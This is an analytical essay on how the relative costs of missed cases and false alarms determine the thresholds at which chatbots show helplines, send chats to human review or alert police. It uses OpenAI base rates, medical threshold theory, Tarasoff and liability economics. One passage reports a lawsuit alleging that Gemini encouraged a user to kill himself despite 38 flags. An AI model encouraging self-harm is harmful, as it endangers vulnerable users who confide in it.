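# Whose costs set the trigger threshold for AI safety interventions

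## What a trigger threshold is and how it follows from costs

A trigger threshold is the level of risk at or above which a system or a reviewer takes a given action. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude check what people write for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, and so does the monitoring software that many schools run on pupils' accounts. When the signs are strong enough, the user may see a helpline number, a human reviewer may read the conversation, or, in the most serious cases, the company may call the police.

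Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also bothers more people who are not, and raising it does the reverse. No real detector avoids both mistakes, so whoever sets the threshold decides, knowingly or not, how many needless interventions are worth accepting to avoid missing one person in danger. Physicians and computer scientists worked out the exact relation between costs and thresholds decades ago. It can be used to calculate the best threshold from the costs, or to infer the costs from a known threshold. Companies rarely publish their thresholds, so outsiders mostly have to work backwards from limited evidence, which makes mistakes easy.

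### From a message to an action

A classifier, meaning a model that sorts text into categories, gives a message a score, usually between 0 and 1. Software then raises a flag if the score reaches a cut-off. Both steps are visible in OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that other developers can build into their products. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Moderation*, shows the output for a single frame of a war film. The frame is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. If each flag depends only on whether the score reaches a cut-off, the cut-off for violence is at most 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38. Outsiders could narrow these ranges by submitting more images, but they can't do the same for ChatGPT's internal monitoring because users never see its scores.

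That internal monitoring also has more stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems (classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, tools that match known files) that flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss it, ban the account, or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It uses human reviewers because software may detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it.

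The score can also apply to one message, one conversation, or an account over several weeks, so a 10% threshold on messages is a different policy from a 10% threshold on accounts. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier worrying conversations and that ChatGPT can use later, because a request that looks ordinary by itself may look different after signs of distress.

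The actions that can follow, roughly from least to most intrusive, are these:

- A helpline message. On Claude's website a classifier puts up a banner with crisis services for the user's country, as Anthropic explained in December 2025.
- A refusal or a more guarded reply. ChatGPT may de-escalate, withhold harmful details or steer the user towards something safer.
- A change of model. OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.
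- Human review, in which a stranger reads what the user wrote. A ban may follow.
- An alert to a relative or friend. OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when the system and its reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults.
- A police report.

Each action has its own threshold, so the same person can be well above the threshold for a helpline message and far below the threshold for a police report. The order of the actions is debatable, since a refusal probably annoys a novelist more than a silent change of model does.

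### Two errors and a low base rate

A missed case, or false negative, is a person at risk for whom the system takes no action. A false alarm, or false positive, is an action the system takes on a person who is not at risk. The number of each that a detector produces depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all people, conversations or messages that are real cases.

The best public base rates for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups of users overlap.

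ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. Suppose a detector flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. Both percentages are assumptions, since OpenAI gave no error rates for its detectors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day, tests the model's replies, not the systems that identify users at risk.

| Weekly users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
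|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,140,000 | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Non-cases | 7,988,000 | 790,812,000 | 798,800,000 |
| Total | 9,128,000 | 790,872,000 | 800,000,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 1.14 million out of 1.2 million, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 99%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are real cases, here 1.14 million out of 9.13 million, or about 12.5%. Seven flags in eight are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

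Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision. Even a detector that missed nobody would have a precision of only 13%, because the false flags come from the 799 million people who are fine. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help much more, cutting false flags to about 800,000 and raising precision to about 59%. With 95% sensitivity, true flags outnumber false ones only when specificity exceeds roughly 99.86%.

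Precision is lower still for rarer signs. With the original 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it is about 6% for users with possible psychosis or mania, under 5% for single messages with signs of suicidal ideation, and below 1% for single messages with signs of psychosis or mania. Growth in the number of users doesn't change these percentages, but it increases the number of people flagged. ChatGPT now has over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the 0.15% still holds, the same detector would produce about 1.7 million true flags and 12 million false ones every week.

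OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a town of 10,000 with one sick resident, if a test flags that resident and just one healthy person, only half its positive results are correct. OpenAI does not say how many false positives it tolerates. The footnote is in a passage about measuring rare events, so it concerns the detectors behind OpenAI's statistics, and the cut-offs that trigger helpline messages or human review could be different.

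The base rates themselves also came from imperfect classifiers. The detector in the table flags 1.14% of all users when the true share is 0.15%, so using its flag rate as the base rate would overstate the true share more than sevenfold. If OpenAI's 0.15% were the raw flag rate of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.05%. If the detector instead raised no false alarms but found only half the real cases, the true share would be 0.3%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it does not describe a correction, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods mature. It seems safest to treat 0.15% as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

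Researchers use the number anyway because they have no others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% figure to other chatbots but acknowledges that doing so may hide real differences between platforms and age groups. Google's Gemini, the second-largest by share, had released no comparable figure as of May 2026.

### Deriving the threshold

Assume for now that the score is calibrated, which means that one can read it as a probability: of all the items scored 0.3, about 30% are real cases. A person has probability p of being a real case. Acting on a real case gains B, and acting on a non-case costs H. The expected gain from acting is p × B, the expected loss is (1 − p) × H, and it makes sense to act when the gain is larger:

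p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold. At exactly that probability the two choices are equally good.

Medicine has long used this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The patient may be sick or healthy, and treated or untreated, and each of these four outcomes has a utility, a number for how good it is. B is the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of not treating them. H is the utility of not treating a healthy patient minus the utility of treating them. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), which equals H / (H + B).

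In computer science, the same rule appears as a loss function, which assigns a cost to each kind of error. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the resulting threshold for two classes when correct answers have no cost: the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. The two vocabularies describe the same threshold because the cost of a missed case equals the benefit that acting would have brought.

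The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so nobody needs to put an absolute value on a life or on an embarrassing phone call to a parent. The base rate does not appear in the formula because it already affects p. When real cases are rare, p is lower for everyone and fewer people exceed the threshold, so rarity is not a reason to set the threshold higher.

Each action needs its own threshold, as some made-up numbers show. If a helpline message does 200 times as much good for a person in danger as harm to a person who is only annoyed by it, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a police visit does twice as much good in a real case as harm in a false one, the threshold is one third. A user whose risk is 5% should therefore get the message but not the visit.

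Human review needs a slightly different treatment because a reviewer supplies information and doesn't directly help anyone. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the equivalent medical problem. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. Here, human review takes the place of the test. If a review has cost c, counting both staff time and the intrusion on the user's privacy, and the reviewer is always right, then review beats doing nothing when p is above c/B and beats acting at once when p is below 1 − c/H. With B and H both at 100 and c at 1, review is worthwhile between 1% and 99%, whereas a company without reviewers would act at 50%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows this range. Still, a company can, without contradicting itself,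 send conversations to reviewers at a fiftieth of the risk at which it would otherwise act, so how readily it flags conversations is little evidence of how readily it would call the police.

### Reading costs back from a threshold

Rearranging the formula shows that if a threshold t is the best choice, one missed case must be as bad as (1 − t) / t false alarms. This number is the implied cost ratio. It is 1 to 1 at a threshold of 50%, 4 to 1 at 20%, 9 to 1 at 10%, and 99 to 1 at 1%. Above 50% the ratio is below one, so a company that acts only at 90% is behaving as if one false alarm were as bad as nine missed cases.

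The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the threshold when the threshold is low. Moving a threshold from 50% to 49% barely changes the ratio, while moving it from 2% to 1% roughly doubles the ratio, from 49 to 99. Thresholds for mild interventions should be low, so even a good estimate of the threshold leaves the costs quite uncertain.

Outsiders who lack the threshold sometimes have the precision, and this is worth something. Every flagged item scored at or above the threshold, so if the scores are calibrated, the share of real cases among the flags cannot be lower than the threshold. The detector in the table has a precision of 12.5%. Its threshold is therefore 12.5% or less, and its implied cost ratio at least 7 to 1. The true ratio might be far higher, since a few very high scores can pull up the precision of a detector with a very low cut-off. (The same ratio reappears as the exchange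 rate in net benefit, a measure that medical researchers use to compare prediction models.)

B and H also depend on who is valuing them. Two patients can face the same risk of bleeding from the same drug, and one can mind it more than the other. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the person deciding weighs the harms of treatment against the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion to that term. A chatbot company that sets a threshold for its users may also have its own costs to consider.

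### When the inversion fails

The reasoning so far assumes calibrated scores. Many classifiers only rank people from less to more worrying, and *To do or not to do* (2021) states that the cost-based threshold does not work with such scores. An outsider often cannot tell which kind a company has. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older OpenAI documentation as saying that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In 2024 OpenAI announced a new moderation model and said its scores were calibrated to reflect how likely content was to match a category. The current guide describes a score as the model's confidence and warns developers that policies built on scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. A developer's cut-off of 0.5 may therefore have meant different things in different years.

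Calibration can also break when a classifier moves from training data to the real world. Engineers often train on a set in which half the examples are real cases, because real cases are otherwise too scarce to learn from. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a rule for adjusting the threshold. If the ratio of positives to negatives is r in training and r′ in deployment, the threshold for equal costs should be r / (r + r′). For balanced training and a real base rate of 0.15%, that is 0.9985. A score of 0.99 from such a classifier corresponds to a real probability of only about 13%, so a cut-off of 0.99 implies that the company treats a missed case as nearly 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who took the cut-off at face value would conclude that the company treats a false alarm as 99 times as bad as a missed case. Correcting this error requires knowing both ratios, and outsiders seldom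 know the training ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the practical advantage of a calibrated classifier as knowing how to move the threshold when the class balance or the costs change.

Recent detectors are decent but not calibrated well enough for very low thresholds. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests several that look for psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations. Two of them produce continuous scores, and their expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the observed frequency, is 0.049 and 0.045. A gap of nearly five percentage points matters little at a threshold of 50%. Around 1%, it could make the implied cost ratio badly wrong, since a true probability of 6% would imply a ratio of about 16 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. (The gap is an average over all scores and may be smaller at the bottom of the scale.) A language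 model used as a judge in the same tests beats both scoring detectors on precision and recall, but it outputs only yes or no, so there is no score threshold from which to calculate a cost ratio.

A calibrated score can still give the probability of something other than danger. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the self-harm category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, so a scene in a novel can deserve a score of 0.95 even though its author is in no danger. The narrower self-harm/intent category covers speakers who express that they are harming themselves or intend to. This is closer to danger, but it still concerns what people say, not what they will go on to do. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fictional scenarios about suicide. Suppose that one in fifty messages on the topic comes from someone in danger, that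 messages on other topics carry no danger, and that the cut-off on the topic score is 0.5. The probability of danger at the cut-off is then 1%, so the implied cost ratio of a missed case to a false alarm is 99 to 1. Mistaking the topic score for the probability of danger would give a ratio of 1 to 1. A ratio of 99 to 1 may be sensible for a banner that takes a second of the reader's attention.

A shortage of reviewers can also push the threshold higher than the costs of error alone would justify. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each of the 9.1 million weekly flags in the table, a company would need about 19,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week. OpenAI has described a "small team" that reviews users who are planning to harm others, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports on a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing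 content in millions of ChatGPT messages. When reviewers are this scarce, the threshold depends on how many flags they can review. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) treats the problem formally and fits the threshold to the available resources as well as to the costs of error. The cost ratio implied by such a threshold understates how much the company minds a missed case. This reading is generous to the company, though, because it also chooses how many reviewers to hire, and a shortage that lasts for years is some evidence of what finding one more case is worth to it.

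The last difficulty is that B measures what the action achieves, which may be small even when the outcome it targets is terrible. Djulbegovic and colleagues show this in their threshold for a decision-maker who weighs harms and benefits equally, which is the harm of treatment divided by the product of its efficacy (the fraction of bad outcomes it prevents) and the severity of the disease. Suppose an intervention does 1 unit of harm to everyone who receives it and aims to prevent an outcome that is 1,000 units bad. The threshold is 0.2% if it prevents half of those outcomes and 10% if it prevents one in a hundred. If it prevents none, no probability is high enough to justify it.

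So a company that shows its helpline message only at 10% might care little about the people it misses, or it might care a lot but doubt that the message helps. The threshold alone can't show which is true, and evidence on whether the message works has to come from elsewhere. B can even be negative, if people who see the message stop confiding in anyone. *To do or not to do* distinguishes predicting an outcome from predicting an action's effect for this kind of reason, since the users at highest risk may not be the ones a helpline message would help most.

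## Why a company and its users would choose different thresholds

The threshold formula, H / (H + B), depends on the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed case. A company and a user can agree that the user's risk is 5% and still disagree about whether to act, because each error harms the company and the user differently.

### What each error costs

If the system misses a user in danger, that user may die, be badly hurt, or just go another month without help. The mildest false alarm, a needless helpline banner, irritates the user for a second. In worse false alarms, a stranger reads an intimate conversation, a parent learns something the user had kept private, or police officers come to the door.

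Part of the harm from a false alarm comes later, if the user decides to say less next time. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* feared that mental health professionals would report them to the authorities or commit them to hospital. One student at an out-of-state university hesitated to tell a counsellor about suicidal thoughts because they didn't know the local reporting laws. A false alarm today can therefore lead to a missed case later, because the user may be at real risk next time and say nothing the system could score.

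A missed case can bring a company a lawsuit, bad press and attention from regulators. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai, 2026) describes suits that accuse AI developers of worsening mental health crises and failing to escalate warning signs. A company's own flags can become evidence against it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it.

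A false alarm takes up the company's reviewers' time and may drive away some customers who dislike feeling watched. It is less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because a user's embarrassment is hard to value in money and the damages would seldom cover a lawyer's fee.

### A model with two parties

Suppose the company bears a share a of the user's loss from a missed case and a share b of the user's loss from a false alarm. By acting on a person with probability p of being a real case, it expects to gain p × aB and lose (1 − p) × bH. It therefore acts when

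p / (1 − p) > bH / (aB).

The left-hand side is the odds that the person is a real case. The user would want action when those odds exceed H/B, so the company's threshold odds are b/a times the user's. The company acts too readily when b is below a, and too rarely when b is above a. The losses that fall on someone else, (1 − a)B and (1 − b)H, are externalised costs of the company's decision.

"Share" is a slightly loose term for a and b, which are ratios of the company's losses to the user's. The losses can differ in kind, such as a reviewer's wages and a user's humiliation, and either ratio can exceed 1. If a user would pay $1 to keep a stranger from reading a conversation and the review costs the company $3 in wages, b is 3.

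Now let H be 1 and B be 50, and compare the user with two imaginary companies.

| Who sets the threshold | a | b | Threshold odds | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 1 | 1/50 | about 2% | 50 to 1 |
| Company that mostly fears misses | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05/25 | about 0.2% | 500 to 1 |
| Company that mostly fears false alarms | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

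Take 1,000 users whose risk is 0.5%, which means five of them are real cases. If the company acts on all 1,000, the users gain 250 and lose 995, so they would rather it didn't act. The company that mostly fears misses acts anyway, because by its own valuation it gains 125 and loses about 50.

If a company acted on 1,000 users whose risk is 20%, those users would gain 10,000 and lose 800. The company that mostly fears false alarms does nothing, because it would gain only 100 and lose 400. In this example, the second mistake harms users about twelve times as much as the first. But there are many more low-risk users than high-risk ones, so either mistake could do more total damage.

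The same company can make both mistakes with different interventions. A helpline message costs it almost nothing, and few people will cancel a subscription over one. Anyone can check whether the message appeared, and a transcript of someone's last conversation without a helpline number would look very bad for the company in court. So b is small and a is fairly large, and the company is likely to set the threshold for the message too low.

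When a flag triggers human review or a call to the police, the company pays staff to handle it and risks a scandal about surveillance. Relatives who sue over a missed case may have to show that the company had a duty to call anyone and that the call would have prevented the death. This makes b large and a small, so the threshold is likely to be too high. Liability can therefore push the threshold too low for cheap, visible actions and leave it too high for costly, intrusive ones. No company publishes a or b, so these are guesses, and a single large verdict or a new statute on chatbots and suicide could change the values.

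Under this model, outsiders also can't work out how users weigh the two errors from the threshold alone. The cost ratio they calculate from it is B/H multiplied by a/b, and they can't separate the two factors. For example, a threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9 to 1. Users could think a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, with the company bearing equal shares of both costs. They could also think it is 90 times as bad, with the company bearing a share of the cost of false alarms ten times as large as its share of the cost of missed cases.

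Only the ratio of b to a affects the threshold, so a company that bears 1% of each loss would choose the threshold its users want. But it would have little reason to build a good detector, because an improvement worth $1 million to users would be worth $10,000 to the company.

### Does liability solve the problem?

One possible solution is to make companies pay for the deaths they fail to prevent. If a were 1, the company would lose as much from a missed case as the user does.

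More liability for missed cases helps if a company now acts too rarely, but makes things worse if it already acts too readily. The threshold of the company that mostly fears false alarms falls from 50% to about 1%, much closer to the 2% that users want. For the company that mostly fears misses, raising a from 0.5 to 1 moves the threshold from 0.2% to 0.1%, further from that 2%.

A defender of liability could reply that courts don't impose liability for every accident, only for negligent ones. The best-known formula for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the sinking of a barge in New York Harbor in January 1944. The *Anna C* broke loose with five other barges after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could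 have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had been away for 21 hours.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking because no one was aboard. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and that the owner is liable if B < PL. Hand found that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damages from the sinking.

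Hand's B stands for the burden of a precaution, whereas B here still means the benefit of acting. For a chatbot, the precaution is the intervention. Its expected burden is (1 − p) × H, and the expected injury it averts is p × B. Failing to act is therefore negligent when p exceeds H / (H + B), which is the user's threshold. A company that trusted the court to apply this test perfectly would expect to pay for misses above that threshold and for nothing below it, so it would have no reason to set a lower one.

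The defender of liability is therefore right in principle, but only if the court counts the whole burden of false alarms. This was fairly easy in the barge case because the owner paid the bargee's wages. Hand also counted a burden on the bargee himself, remarking that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". With a chatbot, most of the burden falls on users who aren't parties to the case.

Suppose a user's risk was 1%. If the court counts the harm that false alarms do to users, the burden of acting is 0.99 and the expected injury is 0.5, so the company was right not to act. If the court counts only the 5% of that harm that the company bears, the burden falls to about 0.05, which is less than the expected injury, so the company was negligent.

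Even a court that counts all the costs may misjudge p, the probability of harm, because it sees the one user who died and not the hundreds who wrote similar things and were fine. Suppose the company's lawyers think there is a 20% chance that a court would wrongly hold it liable for not acting on a user with a 1% risk, if that user died. Not acting has an expected cost to the company of 1% × 20% × 50, or 0.1, while acting costs it about 0.05, so it acts even though the users' threshold is 2%. If false alarms cost the company a fifth of what they cost users, its threshold would rise to 2% too. For Hand's test to work in practice, false alarms must therefore be costly to the company as well as visible to the court.

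### Defensive medicine

Doctors have long faced this imbalance. A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease may be sued for malpractice, whereas the patient or an insurer pays for an unnecessary test. Care that a doctor orders mainly to avoid being sued is called defensive medicine.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. According to a later Hoover Institution account, the economists could compare states that adopted malpractice reforms during that period with states that didn't. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, cut medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

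In the model's terms, the reforms lowered a, doctors raised their thresholds, and patients seem to have lost little. This suggests the old thresholds were too low, at least for the marginal treatments doctors stopped giving.

The estimate may not hold outside heart disease. Decof's *The Truth About Defensive Medicine*, a critique that opposes limits on lawsuits and appears on a law firm's website, objects that Kessler and McClellan generalized from a narrow group of patients to the whole health system. It reports that the Congressional Budget Office, using other data, found no significant difference in spending between states with and without such limits. Several other studies found reductions of 2% to 5%. The incentives make the direction of the effect seem plausible to me, but its size outside cardiac care is uncertain.

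### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Therapists are a closer parallel to chatbot companies, because they hear threats in confidence and must decide whether to tell someone. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told the psychologist Lawrence Moore that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. Poddar did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

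Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

These were her parents' allegations, and the court decided only that they could support a lawsuit. It held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have done so by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

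The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists can't reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. It also applied different thresholds to different interventions. The same court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but the majority accepted much weaker evidence for a warning because a warning doesn't take away the patient's liberty.

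Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought the majority had overlooked some of the harms a duty to warn would cause. Many patients make threats and few carry them out, so the duty would affect far more patients than the few who were dangerous. Therapists would decide at their own legal risk, so Clark expected them to protect themselves in most doubtful cases. He predicted that some patients would then avoid treatment, others would hide their violent thoughts, and violence would increase overall.

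Clark also cited an estimate that psychiatrists already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. If the ratio was twenty to one, the precision of confinement was under 5%. If the psychiatrists' judgements were also calibrated, their threshold was no higher than that, and they were treating one missed violent patient as at least as bad as twenty needless confinements.

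Later California law has made warnings even safer for the therapist. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that since 2013 the duty has been to protect the victim, not specifically to warn. But a therapist who warns both the victim and the police gains immunity from liability. A therapist who fears that a warning would make the patient more dangerous may do something else, but a court could later find that choice negligent. A warning is therefore sometimes the safest choice for the therapist but not for the victim.

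### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicides?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 per 100,000 people. In a state of ten million, that is about 40 more homicides a year. This is a net effect, so it already accounts for any killings that warnings prevented.

An earlier version, in the dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), describes the method. States adopted their laws in different years, and some required warnings while others only permitted them. Edwards used homicide data from death certificates for 1981 to 2003 to compare each state before and after its law. The model controlled for national changes in each year, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, alcohol taxes and police spending.

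Laws that permitted warnings but didn't require them had no significant effect. The effect of mandatory laws was larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws acted through patients who threaten people they know. The laws didn't consistently predict manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, which makes it less likely that they just coincided with a general rise in crime.

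There are still good reasons for caution:

- The estimate has moved. Behar (2010), in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, reproduced the abstract of a draft from January 2010, when the figure was about 9%.
- Legal scholars disagree about which states had which law. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, note that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty where a 2002 review counted 27. Edwards included states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had only signalled that they would impose the duty in a suitable case.
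- The effect is large for the proposed mechanism. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards answers that the relevant group is bigger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment.
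- Econometricians have since shown that before-and-after comparisons of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

In a survey that Johnson and colleagues describe, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their duty under state law, and 41% wrongly believed that they should warn the victim and the police even when the risk seemed low or uncertain. It is hard to see how a difference between mandatory and permissive laws could sharply affect people who don't know which one applies to them. The 41% do fit Clark's prediction, however.

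Mental health professionals also overestimate their legal danger. Of 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006, courts decided 46 for the professional and only 6 for the plaintiff, though the sample leaves out settlements, which might be less favourable to professionals. A threshold depends on the costs the decision-maker expects, so a frightening precedent can lower it even if courts rarely impose liability.

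*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws and no effect among adults. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) examined all fifty states from 1981 to 2013. It found that suicides rose by 9.3% where psychiatrists, but not other doctors, could be liable for malpractice that led to a suicide. Holding other doctors liable reduced suicides by 10.7%.

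Dillbary and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists respond to liability by turning away high-risk patients, while other doctors can't and so take better care of them. Edwards worked on all of these studies, so they don't independently confirm one another. But if the explanation is right, it matters for chatbots, because a company can also turn people away by refusing to discuss suicide or banning the account. A model where the company only decides whether to help leaves out both choices.

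A company can also avoid learning about threats. Lior favours a narrow duty for AI companies to protect people whom their users endanger, but warns that a broad duty might encourage companies to stop monitoring, since a company that never saw a threat may not be liable. In the model, a is higher for a case that reviewers read and dismissed than for one that nobody flagged. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as a defence.

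Lior also argues that such a duty would be easier to impose on software companies than on therapists, because users have weaker legal rights to confidentiality. I would add that weak privacy law lowers b, the share of the harm from a false alarm that the company pays for, but doesn't make the false alarm any less humiliating for the user.

How humiliating a false alarm is also depends on how it is handled. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported that it helped the relationship or left it unchanged, while warnings without any discussion damaged it. A chatbot company could also tell a user before it contacts anyone, where that is safe. But a company that bears 5% of the harm from false alarms gets only 5% of the benefit of making them less harmful.

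### Users who disagree, and people who are not users

So far "the user" has had a single cost ratio, but real users differ. Suppose a missed case has a cost of 50 for every user. A false alarm that alerts the user's family has a cost of 1 for half of users and 9 for the other half, perhaps because their parents would react violently to what they had written. Users with understanding families would want a threshold of about 2%, and users with dangerous families about 15%.

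If the company can't tell the two kinds of user apart, and both are equally common at every level of risk, the best single threshold is about 9%, based on the average harm of 5. Users with understanding families then go without help when their risk is between 2% and 9%, while the others get alerts they don't want when their risk is between 9% and 15%. Letting people choose their own setting would reduce both problems.

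The same person may also want different thresholds at different times. Someone who feels well may want a low threshold to protect them in a future crisis. During the crisis, they may see any interference as a harm, which would make B negative and rule out intervention at any level of risk. Setting B at 50, as in the example, follows the preference the person has when well. Many people would agree with that choice, but it depends on a judgement about autonomy that the formula can't supply.

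Losses to people other than the user also affect the threshold. If a suicide harms the user's relatives as much as it harms the user, the total loss from a missed case in the original example doubles from 50 to 100, and the threshold falls from 2% to 1%. False alarms also harm third parties, for example by panicking parents and diverting police from other work, which raises the threshold again.

When the risk is violence, the user's preferences can be a poor guide to the threshold. Suppose a police visit causes an innocent user a loss of 20, while a missed attack causes a loss of 10 to the attacker, through prison for instance, and 990 to the victims and their families. The threshold is 20/30, or 67%, if only the user's losses count, but 20/1,020, or about 2%, if everyone's do. A company that bears 1% of the loss from missed attacks and half the loss from false alarms would choose 50%, which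 is much closer to the user's threshold than to the one that counts everyone's losses.

Customers who dislike false alarms can switch to a competitor, but potential victims have no such influence, and many have never used the product. Tatiana Tarasoff was not Moore's patient, and the people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had no say in OpenAI's earlier decision not to report the attacker to the police. Losses like theirs affect a company's finances mainly through courts, regulators and the press.

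## Suicide prediction in medical care

Psychiatrists, statisticians and health economists have argued for years about how high a patient's risk of suicide should be before anyone acts on it. They have to defend their thresholds in journals, where the error rates are public, and they mainly count the patient's losses. Medicine still has conflicts of interest, since hospitals have budgets and lawyers too.

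### How accurate are the predictions?

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or national registers. Together the studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases.

| Outcome and type of study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate per year | Precision |
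|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 45% | 95% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 95% | 2.1% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 82% | 91% | 2.1% | 16% |

A cohort study tracks a whole group of patients to see which come to harm. A case-control study compares people who came to harm with people who didn't, often in equal numbers. Researchers have long criticised case-control studies of tests for overstating accuracy. Precision calculated from a sample in which half the people came to harm is also a poor guide to precision in a clinic where 2% do. Spittal and colleagues therefore recalculated precision using base rates from the cohort studies.

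They conclude that the algorithms do no better than the risk scales clinicians have used for decades and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

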